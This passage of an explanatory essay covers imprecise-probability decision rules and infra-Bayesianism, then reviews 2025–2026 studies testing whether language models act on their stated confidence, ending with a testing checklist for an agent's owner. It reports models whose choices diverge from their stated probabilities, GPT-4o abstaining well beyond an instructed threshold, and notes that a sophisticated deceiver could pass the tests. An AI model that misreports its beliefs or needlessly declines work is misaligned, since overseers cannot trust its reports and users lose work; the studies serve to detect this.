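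The best reply is that the agent should look ahead, which would lead it to accept A and then B. Once it holds A, adding B replaces a possible expected loss of 5 with a certain gain of 5, so it would accept B. If it refused A, it would also refuse B and get 0. Bradley and Steele (2014) argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. Chandler also finds Elga's case incomplete in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*.

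Looking ahead solves the problem for the maxmin agent here, but it doesn't work for every rule that uses sets of probabilities. Maximality, a popular rule, excludes an act only if some other act is better under every probability in the set. It excludes "refuse both" as a plan, since taking both is better by 5 at every p, but it permits each refusal when the agent considers one offer at a time. Bradley's *A counterexample to three imprecise decision theories* shows that it is hard to make sense of avoiding ambiguity over time under any of the newer rules discussed by Sarah Moss, Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud. Looking ahead also requires the agent to know which offers are coming. A repair agent that gets its jobs without warning could turn down two whose risks would have cancelled out.

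### Dilation

Evidence can also make a set of probabilities wider, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose the repair agent's probabilities for a fix run from 0.1 to 0.9. Someone tosses a fair coin out of sight. An engineer who has seen both the coin and the fix says "match" if the coin landed heads and the fix works, or if the coin landed tails and the fix fails. Otherwise she says "no match".

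Before she speaks, heads has a probability of exactly 0.5. If the fix works with probability p, then

P(heads given match) = 0.5p / [0.5p + 0.5(1 − p)] = p

After "match", the agent's probabilities for heads therefore run from 0.1 to 0.9. After "no match", the probability of heads is 1 − p, which covers the same range. So the agent knows in advance that it will lose its precise probability whatever the engineer says.

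This changes which bets the agent accepts. Suppose a ticket costs 0.4 and pays 1 on heads. Before the engineer's report, buying it has an expected profit of 0.1. After either report, the lowest expected profit is 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, so a maxmin agent refuses the ticket. If tickets go on sale only after the report is given, the agent would pay almost 0.1 not to hear it.

Defenders of sets of probabilities reply that the wider range is the right response to the evidence. After "match", a ticket on heads pays in exactly the same cases as a ticket on the fix, so an agent with no definite probability for one should have none for the other. This is convincing about what the agent should believe, but it doesn't justify refusing the ticket, because an agent that buys it after either report wins half the time whatever p is. The agent could see this before the report and plan to buy, and it needs a way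 to stick to that plan afterwards.

### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel built such a method into infra-Bayesianism, a theory they began publishing in 2020 to address a wider problem. The usual guarantees for Bayesian learning assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is the true environment. But an agent in a world far larger than itself can't store a complete description of that world, so all its hypotheses may be false.

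In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a partial description, represented by the set of all environments that fit it. One example is "when the test suite passes, the fix works at least 80% of the time", which can be true even if the agent understands nothing else about the client's servers. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst case across those environments. If the description is true and λ = 2, taking a job after each pass guarantees an average of at least 0.8 × 3 − 2 = 0.4.

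The theory's update rule keeps these choices consistent over time. An ordinary maxmin agent conditionalizes each probability function in its set and forgets the cases that didn't happen. An infra-Bayesian agent also keeps, for each function, the probability it gave the evidence and the utility the agent's plan would have earned in the cases now ruled out.

Take the ticket on heads, with a plan to buy it after either report. Suppose the engineer says "match". In the matching cases, buying contributes

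0.6 × 0.5p − 0.4 × 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5p − 0.2

to the plan's overall expected utility. The cases with no match contribute 0.3 − 0.5p. The total is 0.1 for every p. If the agent now declined, only the 0.3 − 0.5p would remain, which is −0.15 at p = 0.9. It therefore buys the ticket, as it had planned, whereas the ordinary maxmin agent would refuse.

With this consistency, an agent's choice can depend on what it would have done in situations it knows didn't arise. Many people find that odd, and the agent has to keep track of a plan for those situations. The guarantee also fails if the partial description is false. If fixes that pass the tests work only 60% of the time, the agent loses an average of 0.2 per job at λ = 2. An agent can hold several partial descriptions and learn which to rely on, but no learning method can undo a permanent early mistake.

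### Sets that never learn

An agent that tries to represent complete ignorance may include every possible starting distribution in its set. It then learns nothing, a problem called inertia. Suppose the set contains every Beta distribution over a method's success rate. After 1,000 successes in a row, an agent starting from Beta(1, 1) would give the next job a 0.999 probability of success. But the set also contains Beta(1, 1,000,000), which still gives about 0.001, and other distributions that give even lower probabilities. The range for the next job still runs from 0 to 1, however many results come in.

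The simplest remedy is to limit α + β, which determines how slowly each member changes with new results. If α + β is 100 for all of them, from Beta(1, 99) to Beta(99, 1), the range of their probabilities after n results has a width of 98/(100 + n). It shrinks from 0.98 at the start to 0.09 after 1,000 results. This works, but the limit rules out possibilities that the agent had no evidence against.

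Another remedy, Alpha Cut, removes any probability function that made the observed evidence too unlikely. Peden and colleagues judge theories by how well they represent ambiguity, how coherent they are and how well they perform. They hope for a theory that does well on all three, but conclude that Alpha Cut does not.

### Precise and imprecise agents in simulation

An agent that learns slowly does measurably worse. In *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2024) simulated agents that bet on a coin of unknown bias. Each round of the game, which is described in their shorter account, *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, has five tosses. After seeing the first four, an agent can bet on the fifth or abstain. At a randomly chosen price δ, a bet on heads wins 1 − δ or loses δ, and a bet on tails wins δ or loses 1 − δ. Agents carry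 what they learn from one round to the next for 1,000 rounds.

One player, the precise one, started from the single distribution Beta(1, 1) and maximized its expected winnings. The others, the imprecise players, started from sets of distributions and used nine different decision rules. The precise player earned significantly more on average over five coin biases from 0.1 to 0.9. Some imprecise players matched it on some coins, but none beat it. It was also better at avoiding an overall loss, even though cautious rules are supposed to be good at that. The cautious players abstained so often early on that they had few winnings to cover their later losses.

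A follow-up, *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions under ambiguity* (Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues, 2024), shows how this happens, using sets of priors that run from Beta(1, 99) to Beta(99, 1). After 24 heads in 25 tosses, the probability of heads still ranges from 0.2 to 0.984. At a price of 0.55, the worst expected payoff is −0.35 for a bet on heads and −0.434 for a bet on tails, so the maxmin player abstains. A player that acts on the probability in its range closest to one-half bets on tails. The precise player, which puts the probability of heads at 0.926, bets on heads and expects to gain 0.376.

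The same study tested the belief and plausibility measures that Smets used, but with a different updating method. The range narrowed slightly, to between 0.206 and 0.976, and performance hardly changed.

Much of the conflict that Radzvilas and colleagues see between representing ambiguity and making good decisions comes from giving every prior in their set the weight of 100 imaginary tosses. A player with the single prior Beta(50, 50) would also have learned slowly, reaching a probability of heads of only 0.592 after 24 heads in 25 tosses. The set of all Beta distributions with α + β = 2 starts out wider than theirs, covering every probability between 0 and 1 for the first toss. After the same 25 tosses it runs only from 0.889 to 0.963, and a maxmin player would bet on heads.

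An earlier simulation, in *Making decisions with evidential probability and objective Bayesian calibration inductive logics* (Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, 2023), supports this reading. Its players used ranges based on confidence intervals, which statisticians use to estimate an unknown frequency. With narrow 50% intervals, players using three of the decision rules did as well as the precise player. With the wider 95% and 99% intervals, they fell slightly behind on every coin except the fair one. Maxmin was among the worst rules throughout.

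All these contests suit a fast learner, because the coin's bias never changes and every player knows that. They don't test the main argument for worst-case rules, which concerns an agent whose model is wrong. The 2024 follow-up wrongly suggests that maxmin would gain if players could also bet on the share of heads in all 5,000 tosses. It assumes the precise player would be confident of a share near one-half, but Beta(1, 1) makes every total from 0 to 5,000 equally likely. Only a player that was already confident the coin was fair would be confident of that share.

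### The designer's choice

The repair agent's owner can treat ordinary jobs differently from rare and dangerous ones. For routine repairs she has hundreds of results, and one bad job does limited harm. On these jobs the agent will learn faster and earn more with a single probability, and a Beta distribution to record how firm it is, than with a wide set of probabilities.

Suppose instead that the agent is considering a change to a client's only backup, at λ = 50. Its best estimate of success is 0.99, but the system is unfamiliar and the agent can't rule out any probability from 0.9 to 0.999. The threshold is 0.98, so an agent acting on 0.99 would go ahead and expect to gain 0.49. If the true probability is 0.9, going ahead loses 4.1 on average. The maxmin rule avoids that loss by declining, and if the true probability is 0.999, declining gives up an expected gain of only 0.95.

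For a simple choice between acting and declining, the maxmin agent makes the same decision as a precise agent that uses the lower end of the range. The owner therefore doesn't need new software, but she does need a defensible lower end, and at λ = 50 moving it from 0.979 to 0.981 reverses the decision. The lower end also affects what the agent can learn, because the repair agent sees results only for the jobs it takes, whereas the simulated players saw every toss whether or not they bet. If she sets the lower end at 0.5 for every unfamiliar kind of job, the agent will decline them all whenever λ is above 1 and never get the results that could narrow the range. She would have to give it practice jobs or trials on copies, where a failure does little harm.

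## Testing whether an agent acts on its stated probabilities

Suppose the repair agent is well calibrated but takes every job clients offer. At λ = 4, each job it gives a 0.7 chance of success loses 0.5 on average. Its stated probabilities are accurate but don't affect which jobs it takes, so an owner who checked only its calibration would miss the fault.

A language model can easily state one probability and act on another. It produces the probability and the decision in reply to separate questions, and nothing guarantees that it bases both on the same estimate. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Pal and colleagues that well-calibrated reports do not necessarily lead to consistent actions. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 test in different ways whether models act on their stated probabilities, and at first sight their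 results conflict.

### Coding contracts

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, first asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Stronger Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, while the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

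A second experiment added the choice to accept or decline each task. The model received nine contracts in sequence, each for one coding task. If it accepted, it earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code. The prompt included an instruction to maximize profit, and the earlier contracts and their results remained in the model's context. For each new contract, the model stated its probability of success and then accepted or declined in the same reply.

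Barkan and colleagues ran 512 of these sequences per model. They drew the tasks from 271 that every model could solve and 193 that none could, with an equal chance of each kind, and adjusted the set slightly for two models that came out later. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model that predicted its success perfectly would earn 50 cents a contract.

Experience helped some models much more than others. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, and its profits rose, although its stated probabilities fell only a little. GPT-4.1's probabilities and choices hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Every model's average stated probability remained above 0.5 even after feedback showed that it had failed about half the time.

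To find out whether the models acted on these probabilities, Barkan and colleagues grouped the contracts by the model's profit so far, w. Within each group, they looked for the threshold that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. These thresholds correctly sorted nearly all the decisions of every model. At its threshold p, a model should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so its utility function u must satisfy

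p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

Suppose a model's threshold is 0.7 when its profit is zero. Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 gives 0.7 + 0.3 × u(−1) = 0, so u(−1) = −2.33. The model acts as if losing a dollar were 2.33 times as bad as gaining one is good. Repeating the calculation at each level of profit gives the whole utility function. Every model was risk-averse, and its utility rose with profit.

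Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given the models' estimates. This is a fairly weak sense of "rational", because they fitted the thresholds and utilities to the same choices they were explaining. A model that maximized profit, as the prompt asked, would have used a threshold of 0.5. The measure of fit also gives a high score to any model that accepts nearly everything. If a model accepts 95% of contracts, a threshold of zero matches 95% of its decisions, whatever probabilities it states.

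The risk aversion did help the models, because a threshold above 0.5 partly corrects for probabilities that are too high. But the benefit is accidental and would disappear if someone fixed the overconfidence without changing the threshold.

In a third experiment, ten models worked on 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports. After each of up to 70 steps, they stated their probability of eventual success. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident, and the reasoning models did no better than the rest. The models could not give up a task for a fee or a saving, so the experiment doesn't test whether their choices match their estimates. An agent that acted consistently on such overconfident estimates would keep working on repairs that are going to fail.

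### Penalties that barely change the choice

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested models against a threshold set in advance. Their test, RiskEval, uses the repair agent's payoffs, but models answer or abstain instead of taking or declining a job. They varied λ from 0.1 to 100 and left the models to work out the threshold. Ten models answered questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions, and from two easier sets on science and school mathematics.

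The main measure is policy consistency, the share of questions on which a model's choice agrees with the threshold rule applied to its own stated confidence. At λ = 100 the threshold is 0.99, so answering with a stated confidence of 0.67 is inconsistent. Wang and colleagues also calculated what each model would have scored if an external program had applied the rule. The table gives results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Scores are points per question divided by 1 + λ, which keeps the largest penalties from dominating the average.

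| Model | Average confidence | Policy consistency | Score from its own choices | Score with the rule applied outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 0.76 | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next, thinking | 0.94 | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The models kept answering almost everything as the penalty for wrong answers rose. Their stated confidence also stayed the same, as it should, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. GPT-5-nano failed most clearly, because it gave its answers about an even chance of being right on average but still answered when it needed a probability above 0.9 to justify answering.

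An invented example shows how to read the last two columns. Suppose the repair agent takes all 100 of these jobs at λ = 4, where the threshold is 0.8:

| Stated probability | Jobs | Fixes that worked | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 36 | 36 − 4 × 4 = 20 |
| 0.85 | 40 | 28 | 28 − 12 × 4 = −20 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 8 | 8 − 12 × 4 = −40 |

The agent earns −40 from its own choices. If the owner applies the threshold to the stated probabilities, the agent skips the last group and earns 0. If she also corrects the probabilities to match the observed frequencies, the agent skips the middle group too and earns 20. Of the 60-unit shortfall, 40 units come from ignoring its stated probabilities and 20 from miscalibration.

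Applying the rule from outside removed 0.45 of GPT-5-mini's loss of 0.537. The rest is due to overconfidence, since abstaining on every question would have scored 0. At these penalties, all ten models would have done better by abstaining on everything than by following their stated confidence. Wang and colleagues say the models' confidence often reflects their uncertainty but the models fail to use it. On this exam, however, the models were also badly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.47 or more. The description fits the science questions better, where GPT-5-mini's ECE was 0.09 and applying the rule raised its average score over all penalties from 0.252 to 0.320.

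Policy consistency counts near misses and gross errors equally. Qwen3-Next was inconsistent on half the hard questions, but its confidence was usually high enough to fall just short of the threshold. By its own probabilities, its choices lost very little expected score, but it had the worst score in the table because those probabilities were wrong. Policy consistency therefore needs to be reported alongside the distance between the confidence and the threshold.

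The prompt's request for the model's "best answer" along with its confidence may explain part of the result, because that wording encourages answering. When Wang and colleagues also told the model to use its confidence to decide whether to abstain, almost nothing changed, but the prompt still included the request for a best answer.

### Confidence as a cause of abstention

A model's confidence could correlate with its choices without influencing them. For instance, hard questions might both lower its confidence and contain words that prompt it to decline. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues addressed this problem in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek and Qwen 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each. In the first round, the models had to answer. The researchers recorded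 the probability each model gave its chosen option, corrected by temperature scaling, and separately asked the model to state its confidence.

In the second round, the same questions had a fifth option, to abstain, which GPT-4o chose 56.6% of the time. Its first-round confidence predicted which questions it abstained on, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its topic or how easily a search could find relevant text. When its confidence was about 77%, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer.

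Confidence alone only weakly predicted whether GPT-4o abstained. The pseudo-R² was 0.11, where 0 means no better than guessing from the overall abstention rate and 1 means perfect prediction. Abstaining improved accuracy only modestly, from 63.7% on all questions to 69.1% on those it answered. Of all questions, GPT-4o got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on the rest. It would have scored higher by answering everything if the penalty λ for a wrong answer were below about 1.5, and by answering nothing if λ were above about 2.2.

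The causal evidence comes from Gemma 3, a model whose activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) can be inspected. Kumaran and colleagues averaged the activations over 25 questions on which Gemma strongly favoured an answer over abstaining, and over 25 on which it favoured one only slightly. On 500 new questions, they then shifted Gemma's activations by adding or subtracting the difference between the two averages. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions when its activations were left unchanged, 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence.

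So something inside the model that varies with confidence also controls abstention, though it is less certain that this is confidence in the answer. The researchers chose the two sets of questions by the gap between the probabilities of the best answer and the abstain option, so the intervention may partly act on the inclination to abstain. They estimate that shifts in confidence account for 67% of the effect and changes in the decision rule for 26%. But their measure of the confidence shift includes the fall in the abstain option's probability, which is nearly the same as the choice it is supposed to explain.

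The last round told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it did not follow the instruction exactly. The threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly

1.80 × confidence − 97.6

in percentage points. At 80% confidence this gives 46%, whereas an agent that followed the instruction would switch at 80%. GPT-4o was therefore much too cautious by the stated rule. Abstaining was cheap in this prompt, however, since it meant asking an all-knowing adviser. The weight on confidence ranged from 0.66 for Gemma to 1.80 for GPT-4o, and only DeepSeek, at 1.05, came close to the ideal of 1.

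These results come from models already known to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues excluded Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second round. Gemma mostly failed to follow the instructed thresholds until the researchers tried 20 rewordings of the prompt and kept the one that worked best. The experiment shows that a model can use its confidence to abstain, but it is weaker evidence that a model will do so under an ordinary prompt.

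Verbal confidence and the calibrated token probabilities were only weakly correlated, at 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped predict abstention even when the researchers already knew the other. A model's stated confidence is therefore at best one of several signals behind its choice.

### Two tests that need no penalty

The tests so far either set a penalty or fit one. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) derives two conditions that can be tested without knowing the agent's utilities. Any roughly rational agent that acts on its stated probability must meet both.

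The first is that the act adds no information about the outcome once the probability is known. Let θ be 1 if a patient has a disease and 0 if not, p the probability an agent states, and a the act it chooses. Suppose the agent's choice depends on the case only through p, apart from random variation. Among cases with the same p, each act is then equally likely whether or not the patient is ill. By Bayes' rule,

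P(θ given p and a) = P(θ given p) × P(a given p and θ) / P(a given p) = P(θ given p)

This holds even if the probability is inaccurate. Suppose the repair agent gives 100 jobs a 0.7 probability of success, takes 50 and declines 50, and the owner tries all the fixes on copies. If the fixes work for 45 of the jobs it took but only 25 of those it declined, the agent is perfectly calibrated at 0.7 but still fails the test, because it chose jobs using information that its stated probability leaves out.

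The second condition is that choices shift in order as the probability rises. Let act a have utility u(a, 1) if the patient is ill and u(a, 0) if not, and let d be the difference, u(a, 1) − u(a, 0). The act's expected utility at probability p is then v(p) = u(a, 0) + p × d. To allow for an agent that doesn't always choose the same act, let q be the mix of acts it chooses at p, and suppose this mix maximizes q·v(p) − C(q). Here q·v(p) is the average expected utility of the mix, and C is some fixed cost that can make mixing worthwhile. If the agent chooses q at p and q′ at a higher probability p′, each mix must be at least as good as the other where the agent chose it:

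q·v(p) − C(q) ≥ q′·v(p) − C(q′)

q′·v(p′) − C(q′) ≥ q·v(p′) − C(q)

Adding the two lines cancels C and leaves

(p′ − p) × (q′·d − q·d) ≥ 0

The average d of the chosen acts therefore cannot fall as the probability rises. For the repair agent, d is 1 + λ for taking a job and 0 for declining, so it must take at least as large a share of the jobs it gives a probability of 0.8 as of those it gives 0.7. A doctor who can diagnose a patient as healthy, defer, or diagnose the disease should shift towards the later options in that list as the probability of disease rises. The test is whether any values of d would put the agent's choices in such an order.

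Each test catches agents that the other misses. For example, an agent that states random numbers and acts at random passes the first test, because its acts reveal nothing about the outcome. Yamin and colleagues prove that such data can show only whether the two conditions hold. If an agent passes both tests, some near-rational agent that held the stated probabilities would have behaved the same way. Passing doesn't prove that the tested agent holds them, and a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass.

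The tests used GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model judged 200 cases, five times each, in four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, infant fever and infant crying. It stated a probability in one conversation and chose an action in another, so the first reply could not influence the second.

All 16 pairs of model and task failed the first test. To measure by how much, Yamin and colleagues trained a program to predict the outcome from the stated probability, with and without the agent's act. Adding the act lowered the squared error by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 5.1% for DeepSeek, 6.2% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 15.2% for Llama. The improvement was clearly above zero in only eight of the 16 pairs. It also varied by task, and for DeepSeek it was 22% on heart disease and zero on diabetes.

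The results of the second test were better. Choices moved strictly in order in nine pairs, were compatible with a weaker ordering in six, and violated the order in one (Llama on infant fever).

A model can fail the first test without hiding anything. If an agent's estimate is 0.74 for one job and 0.66 for another and it rounds both to 0.7, its choices can still reveal which estimate was higher. Its choices can also add information if the estimate varies slightly between conversations, because each choice then gives a second, independent reading of the estimate. Rounding and variation could largely explain the strongest models' small failures, but Llama's are harder to explain this way.

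They also checked the probabilities separately from the choices. A model's probability of disease should equal the weighted average of the probabilities it would give after learning one more fact about the patient, as in the reflection principle. All the models typically missed this average by more than a statistical baseline did, and the models whose probabilities best matched their choices did not necessarily come closest.

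### Inferring utilities from choices

If an agent's choices follow its stated probabilities, an observer can work out what it is trying to achieve. For example, when a medical agent fails to ask a patient a useful question, its developer wants to know whether it was overconfident about the diagnosis or reluctant to ask questions, because the two problems need different fixes.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) infer such costs for the same models and medical tasks. Calling the patient ill has an expected cost of 1 − p times the cost of a false alarm, calling the patient healthy has an expected cost of p times the cost of a missed case, and deferring has a fixed cost. Suppose a model switches from "healthy" to deferring at p = 0.1 and from deferring to "ill" at p = 0.6. The expected costs of the two options are equal at each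 switch, so if a false alarm costs 1, deferring costs 0.4 and a missed case costs 4. Real choices are noisier, so the researchers assume that the chance of an act falls exponentially with its expected cost, and look for the costs that make the observed choices most likely.

The best-fitting error penalties, combined with the stated probabilities, matched 61% to 82% of decisions, depending on the model. The penalties that the models reported when asked matched only 24% to 60%. An owner who asks an agent how it weighs errors may therefore get an answer that poorly matches its behaviour.

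Telling a model to use particular costs usually moved its implied costs in the right direction, but sometimes too little, too far or the wrong way. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to get close to the specified costs, and DeepSeek was the most likely to move in the wrong direction.

When the prompt included the correct probability, the models deferred less, as if they now assigned a higher penalty to deferring. Predictions that changed only the probability and kept the penalties fixed had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvement in decisions. Re-estimating the penalties from the new decisions raised the correlation to 0.75, though part of that rise is automatic because those same decisions were being predicted. An owner who corrects an agent's probability can't assume that the agent will apply its old threshold to the new number.

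All these inferences assume that the agent acts on the probability it states. If the repair agent starts taking jobs when its stated probability reaches 0.9, its λ appears to be 9. But if it is acting on an unstated estimate of 0.75 in those cases, its λ is 3. Noise in the stated probabilities matters less. In Yamin and colleagues' checks, shifting them by about 10% changed the typical cost estimate by no more than 2.5%.

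A test that uses only an agent's choices, without its stated probabilities, still can't easily separate its beliefs from its utilities. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, models an agent that chooses each act with a probability proportional to exp(α × expected utility). At α = 0 it chooses at random, and as α grows it approaches perfect maximization. In simulations, choices alone were enough to estimate α well but barely narrowed down the beliefs and utilities, because a change in one can offset a change in the other. Savage's theorem avoids this only by assuming that the agent has preferences over every possible act. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* avoids it most directly, by giving the model its utilities and using tasks whose correct probabilities are known.

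### Why the studies disagree

The four studies set the models different problems and held them to different standards.

| Study | What the prompt specified | When the model gave its probability | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues | Win or lose $1, with warnings about overconfidence | Just before the decision, in the same reply | The threshold that best fits the choices |
| Wang and colleagues | A penalty from 0.1 to 100 | With the answer | The threshold that the penalty implies |
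| Kumaran and colleagues | An option to abstain, later with a threshold | Before abstaining was possible | Whether confidence predicts and changes abstention |
| Yamin and colleagues | No costs | In a separate conversation | No extra information in the act, and choices in order |

Suppose the repair agent takes a job exactly when it states a probability of at least 0.7, whatever the penalty. A fitted threshold explains all its choices, its confidence predicts which jobs it declines, and it passes both of Yamin and colleagues' tests. But it fails RiskEval at λ = 9, because it takes jobs it rates between 0.7 and 0.9, which it should decline at that penalty. The agent uses its probabilities but doesn't adjust to the stakes, and only a test that varies the penalty can show this.

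The form of the instruction matters too. A model given a penalty of 9 has to work out that it needs a probability of 0.9 to justify answering, whereas Kumaran and colleagues told it the threshold. RiskEval also encouraged answering by asking for a best answer, while the second round of the abstention study encouraged abstaining. Its prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did, and that it was "better to be safe than sorry".

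Stating the probability first may itself make choices more consistent. When Yamin and colleagues put GPT-5's own earlier estimate into the prompt, the share of its decisions that matched its implied costs rose from 75% to 100% with high reasoning. In the coding contracts, each model also wrote down its probability immediately before deciding, so the good results there may not carry over to an agent that acts without first writing down a number.

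Few models appear in more than one of the studies, so differences between models may also contribute. The newest models tested, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, date from 2025, so the results are a weak guide to models released since. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, from September 2026, gives some reason to expect improvement. It finds that weaker models' thresholds changed when the researchers reworded the same decision, while the strongest models' thresholds mostly did not. The strongest models also came closer to stating a probability and then applying the given rule to it, though they did not match the rule exactly. A threshold that stays the same across wordings can still be wrong for the stakes.

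### A checklist for a new agent

The owner of the repair agent can test it on practice jobs that use copies of programs, so that she sees how each fix turns out even if the agent declines the job.

- Ask for the probability in one conversation and the decision in another, and repeat both several times to see how much they vary by chance. Then run the test again in the form the agent will use at work.
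- Use several penalties, such as λ = 0.25, 1, 4, 9 and 99, on the same jobs. Include jobs that the agent puts on both sides of each threshold, since a job at 0.3 says little about whether it can tell λ = 4 from λ = 9.
- State the penalty in some runs and the threshold in others. An agent that follows the threshold but ignores the penalty can use its probabilities, and may only need a program to do the arithmetic.
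- Reword the prompt a few times without changing the stakes, and avoid wording that favours either answering or declining.
- Record policy consistency and the average distance from the threshold when the agent is inconsistent. Compare the consistency with that of an agent that takes every job and one that declines every job.
- Check that the share of jobs the agent takes rises with its stated probability at each penalty.
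- Among jobs with the same stated probability, compare the success rates of those it took and those it declined. To tell 75% from 65% with any confidence, she needs about 170 jobs in each group.
- Calculate the total utility of the agent's own choices, of the threshold applied to its stated probabilities, of the threshold applied to corrected probabilities, and of declining everything. Fit the correction on separate jobs.
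- If the second total is much higher than the first, let a program outside the agent apply the threshold. If the third is much higher than the second, correct or retrain the probabilities first.
- Repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or the kind of job changes.
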